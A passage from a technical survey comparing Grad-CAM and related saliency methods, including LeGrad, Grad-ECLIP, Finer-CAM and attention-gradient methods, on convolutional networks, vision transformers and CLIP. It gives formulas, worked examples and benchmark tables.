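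XGrad-CAM has no clear advantage over Grad-CAM outside its inventors' experiments. It did worse in the test by Poppi and colleagues and slightly worse in the one by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Both tests used versions of VGG-16, a network on which XGrad-CAM could have outperformed Grad-CAM.

| Study | Network | Target layer | Measure | Ranking, best first | Could the three methods differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
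| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16 | Last convolutional | ADCC | Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM | Yes |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Last convolutional | ADCC | Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM | Only Grad-CAM++ |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | Last convolutional | ADCC | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ level | Only Grad-CAM++ |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101 | Last convolutional | ADCC | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Only Grad-CAM++ |
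| Desai and Ramaswamy | VGG-16 | Last convolutional | Average drop with equal areas | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Yes, XGrad-CAM not tested |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | VGG-16 with a blind area | Last convolutional | Share of heatmap in the blind area | Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Yes |
| Choe and colleagues | VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, all with pooling | Last convolutional | Localization at the best threshold | CAM level with later training methods | Not tested; Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM would match CAM |
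| *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* | The same three | Last convolutional, or the pixels | Pixel average precision | CAM, integrated gradients, pixel gradients | Not tested; Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM would match CAM |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | VGG-11, ResNet-18, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny | End of the shallowest stage | ARCC | LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ | Yes, but only Grad-CAM++ tested |

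## Vision transformers and image-text models, 2021 to 2026

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to one has to decide what to use instead. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and the network adds one more token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. Twelve blocks then update all 197 tokens. Each block mixes them by attention, which computes an output for token i as a weighted average over all tokens j:

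oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The query q, key k and value v are learned linear functions of a token, and d is their length. Each block runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and adds their combined output to the old token. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. After the last block, a linear layer turns the class token into the class scores.

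### Patch tokens as a grid

Let zᵢₖ be the k-th number in the token of patch i. For a fixed k, the 196 patches give a grid of 14 by 14 values, which can serve as a feature map. ViT-B/16 then has 768 feature maps, one for each embedding dimension, and the class token has no place in the grid. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, write Grad-CAM for tokens as

αₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂y/∂zᵢₖ and heatmap(i) = ReLU( (1/d) Σₖ αₖ zᵢₖ )

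where n is the number of patches and d is now the length of a token.

The numerical example fits this form if its four cells are patches with the tokens (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3). With the same gradients, the heatmap is again [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5], up to a constant. The objection to averaging therefore also applies to tokens.

### Zero gradients after the last block

If the classifier uses only the class token, the score is y = w · z_class + b. The patch tokens that leave the last block don't appear in this formula, so their gradients are all zero and the heatmap is blank. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out this problem in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The patch tokens that enter the last block do have gradients, because the class token attends to them in that block. The target layer must therefore be the input to the last block or something earlier.

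Including the class token when averaging the gradients is common and can hide this problem, because the channel weight after the last block is then wₖ/n instead of zero. The heatmap shows Σₖ wₖzᵢₖ for each patch i and looks normal, although none of these patch tokens can affect the score. Multiplying each token by its own gradient would correctly give zero for every patch.

Including the class token is easier to justify at earlier blocks, and Bousselham and colleagues found that it helped slightly. They got the best results for ViT-B/16 at block 8 of 12. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the output of the second-to-last block. Instead of the patch tokens, Chefer and colleagues use the last block's attention weights from the class token to the patches, with one feature map per head.

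*Grad-CAM* can therefore mean quite different things in papers on transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of such adaptations, adds attention outputs and the activations of the small fully connected networks to the list of possible feature maps. It finds that the choice of feature map is often implicit.

Bousselham and colleagues compared the token version of Grad-CAM with the attention version, which they call AttentionCAM, on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the average accuracy was 26.9% for the token version and 33.5% for AttentionCAM, where lower is better. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, AttentionCAM's scores were within 0.01 points of those that Chefer and colleagues had published under the name Grad-CAM.

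### Tokens with negative values

Token values can be positive or negative, so zero no longer means that a pattern is absent, as it does after a ReLU. A negative value can count as support for the class if its channel weight is also negative.

The numerical example shows how arbitrary the zero point is. Suppose a network subtracts 1 from every value of A2 = [0, 0; 1, 3] and compensates with a larger bias in the next layer. The scores and gradients stay the same, but Grad-CAM's weighted sum falls by 0.5 in every cell. The bottom left cell drops from 0.5 to 0 and disappears from the heatmap.

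The problem is worse for XGrad-CAM because it divides by the sum of the map's activations. The table shows its channel weight for A2 after different shifts, with gradients of [1, −1; 3, −1].

| Amount subtracted from A2 | Sum of activations | XGrad-CAM weight | Grad-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | −0.4 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

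A tiny shift can reverse the sign of the weight without changing any prediction. Grad-CAM++ also loses a safeguard. When a map's sum can be negative, the method's coefficients can become extreme, even for the positive gradients it keeps. These problems follow from the formulas, but the comparisons below include only Grad-CAM, so they don't show how often the problems occur in trained transformers.

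### Gradients at the attention weights

Attention weights come out of a softmax, so they are never negative, and a weight near zero means almost nothing passes from one token to another. These properties make them a more natural place to apply gradient times activation. Attention rollout, an older method, multiplies the attention matrices of all blocks together without using gradients, so its heatmap is the same for every class.

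Chefer and colleagues made the calculation depend on the class. For each block b they compute

Āᵇ = I + mean over heads of max(∇Aᵇ ⊙ Rᵇ, 0)

Here Aᵇ is the matrix of attention weights, ∇Aᵇ is the gradient of the class score with respect to Aᵇ, and Rᵇ is the relevance of Aᵇ, computed with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the identity matrix I accounts for the part of each token that skips the attention step. The heatmap consists of the patch entries in the class token's row of the product Ā¹ · Ā² · … · Āᴮ.

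On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the mean overlap with the outlines was 61.95% for this method, 55.42% for rollout and 40.82% for the attention version of Grad-CAM. This method also did best in tests that removed pixels. Using only the last block still gave 59.93%, so most of the advantage over Grad-CAM doesn't come from combining blocks. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights gave 59.88%, so the gradient added only about two points on these photographs, although the relevance scores also depend on the class.

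*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models that combine images and text. It weights attention by its gradient, without the relevance scores, and later papers often use it as a baseline. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) questions the practice of keeping only positive gradients, and uses the full gradient or its absolute value instead. The absolute value is meant to isolate the behaviour of attention from that of the classifier, but it also removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class.

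### What an attention gradient contains

LeGrad drops the attention weights and uses only their gradients. At each block l, Bousselham and colleagues apply the classifier to the average of the tokens, which gives an intermediate score sˡ. The value for patch j is

LeGrad(j) = average over blocks, heads and tokens i of max(∂sˡ/∂aˡᵢⱼ, 0)

This seems to go against the finding that gradients need activations to locate the evidence. But since the output is oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, the chain rule gives

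∂s/∂aᵢⱼ = (∂s/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

The gradient at an attention weight is already a product of a gradient and the value vector of patch j. It measures how much the score would rise if token i attended more to that patch. Multiplying it by the attention weight gives the patch's contribution through this step.

Suppose the four patches have the value vectors from the example, and the score's gradient at the class token's output is (2, 1).

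| Patch | Value vector | Attention weight | Attention gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0) | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Bottom right | (0, 3) | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |

Raw attention would highlight the top right patch, which contributes nothing. The bottom right patch contributes the most, although the gradient is largest at the top left.

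Zhao and colleagues developed Grad-ECLIP for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text by comparing a vector for each. This matching score takes the place of the class score. Their heatmap is

H(i) = ReLU( Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c ), where w_c = ∂S/∂o_c

S is the matching score, o is the class token's attention output in the last block, and c runs over the entries of the vectors. With λᵢ = 1, the sum is the attention gradient from the table. With λᵢ equal to the attention weight, it is the product in the last column. In CLIP, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches, so the heatmap looks like raw attention. Grad-ECLIP therefore rescales the similarities q · kᵢ to between 0 and 1 and uses them as λᵢ instead of the softmax weights.

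As in Grad-CAM, each w_c is a single number for all patches, but it needs no averaging because the class token has only one output vector. Attention works here much as global average pooling does in CAM, except that it weights the patches unequally. Zhao and colleagues run the attention layer with one head instead of CLIP's several, so the heatmap explains a slightly altered network.

### Results against Grad-CAM

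Bousselham and colleagues tested the methods on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. All values are percentages.

| Measure | Grad-CAM on tokens | Attention times gradient (Chefer and colleagues) | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | 22.86 | 17.70 | 13.97 |
| Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | 45.26 | 49.28 | 52.27 |
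| Average precision for object outlines, ImageNet | 70.30 | 78.29 | 82.49 |
| Overlap with labelled points, OpenImages | 8.72 | 5.87 | 48.38 |

LeGrad scores best on every measure, but its very large lead on OpenImages probably overstates its advantage, because that test thresholds every heatmap at 0.5 and the best threshold differs between methods. LeGrad leads Grad-CAM by 12 points in average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

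The Grad-CAM results also look unreliable. The first two rows use the true class. Using the predicted class instead changes Grad-CAM's scores to 36.52 and 32.01, a shift of more than 13 points each, while LeGrad's change by only 1.1 and 2.0 points. On the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 56.31% after removing Grad-CAM's most relevant pixels first and 40.98% after removing its least relevant first, so reversing the ranking would have given a better result. The best target layer for a small model may be a poor one for a large model.

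Grad-CAM also did badly when Zhao and colleagues tested it on the original CLIP. They measured accuracy while removing or restoring up to half of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph, and used a separate set of images with outlined objects for the pointing game.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18.5% |
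| Attention times gradient (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47.1% |
| Grad-ECLIP with λ = 1 | 0.254 | 0.372 | 83.6% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89.0% |

Grad-ECLIP keeps most of its lead when the attention weights are removed, so the lead comes mainly from multiplying the gradient by the value vector. Neither paper tested multiplying each patch token by its own gradient, the token version of HiResCAM, so it is unclear how much of Grad-CAM's poor performance comes from averaging the gradients and how much from using patch tokens at all.

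Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to predict which of two captions CLIP would match more strongly to an image, which tests understanding more directly than a question about trust. The participants were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. But everyone did the part without heatmaps first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also didn't include Grad-CAM heatmaps.

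### Differences between similar classes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, changed the quantity that Grad-CAM differentiates. Two similar bird species share most of their features, so their heatmaps look alike. Finer-CAM subtracts part of the score of a similar class d from the score of the target class c:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂(y_c − γy_d)/∂Aᵏ(i, j) = αₖ(c) − γ · αₖ(d)

Suppose A1 responds to a blue body and A2 to the colour of the wings. If the channel weights are 3 and 2 for the target species and 3 and 0 for the similar one, Grad-CAM gives the heatmap [12, 0; 2, 6], which is highest on the body. With the default γ = 0.6, the weights become 1.2 and 2, and the heatmap becomes [4.8, 0; 2, 6], which is highest on the wings.

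Srinivas and Fleuret identified a problem with functions shared by all the class scores. Taking a difference also reduces this problem, but at γ = 0.6, 40% of such a function remains.

Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image encoder and averaged the weights over the three most similar classes. To compute their own measure, relative drop, they masked the top 5% of pixels and subtracted the fall in confidence for the most similar class from the fall for the target class.

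| Dataset | Measure | Grad-CAM | With Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| Birds-525 | Relative drop | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| CUB-200 birds | Deletion | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| CUB-200 birds | Relative drop | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| CUB-200 birds | Share of heatmap in the object's box | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Cars | Relative drop | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Cars | Share of heatmap in the object's box | 0.561 | 0.565 |

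Finer-CAM hardly changes deletion scores. It consistently raises the relative drop, but that metric measures almost exactly what Finer-CAM is designed to find. The result also depends on the reference class. On Birds-525, the relative drop was 0.198 when the comparison used only the second most likely class, and 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM, when it used only the fourth. The boxes enclose whole birds and cars, so they can't be used to check whether a heatmap found the right detail. Finer-CAM is best understood as explaining why the network chose one class over a similar one, which is a different question from Grad-CAM's. Zhang and colleagues also apply it successfully to LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

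### What depended on convolution

The chain-rule argument for internal gradients also applies to vision transformers, because it doesn't depend on convolution. Stopping backpropagation at a late layer still removes the part of the gradient that is the same for every class, and multiplying by activations still separates contribution from sensitivity. LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP both do this through the value vectors.

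Results are mixed on how many transformer blocks an explanation should use. Grad-ECLIP worked best on CLIP's image encoder when it used only the last block. In a test of matching captions to images, its insertion score minus its deletion score fell from 0.033 with one block to 0.027 with two and −0.044 with four. LeGrad, however, needed more blocks as models grew larger. Bousselham and colleagues attribute this to larger models gathering information for the class token over more blocks. A single late target layer may therefore miss part of the evidence in a large transformer.

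The assumption that each location in a feature map describes the same location in the image depended most on convolution. A cell in a convolutional network can draw only on a limited area around it, while a token in a vision transformer can draw on any patch from the first block onward. Skip connections preserve some of the token's original content, but by the late blocks it may no longer describe mainly its own patch. Bousselham and colleagues observe that attention often concentrates on a few background patches, and that heatmaps for SigLIP, another image-text model, had the same bright background areas for every text. To remove these areas, they made a heatmap for the uninformative text "a photo of" and erased every location where its value exceeded 0.8 from the other heatmaps.
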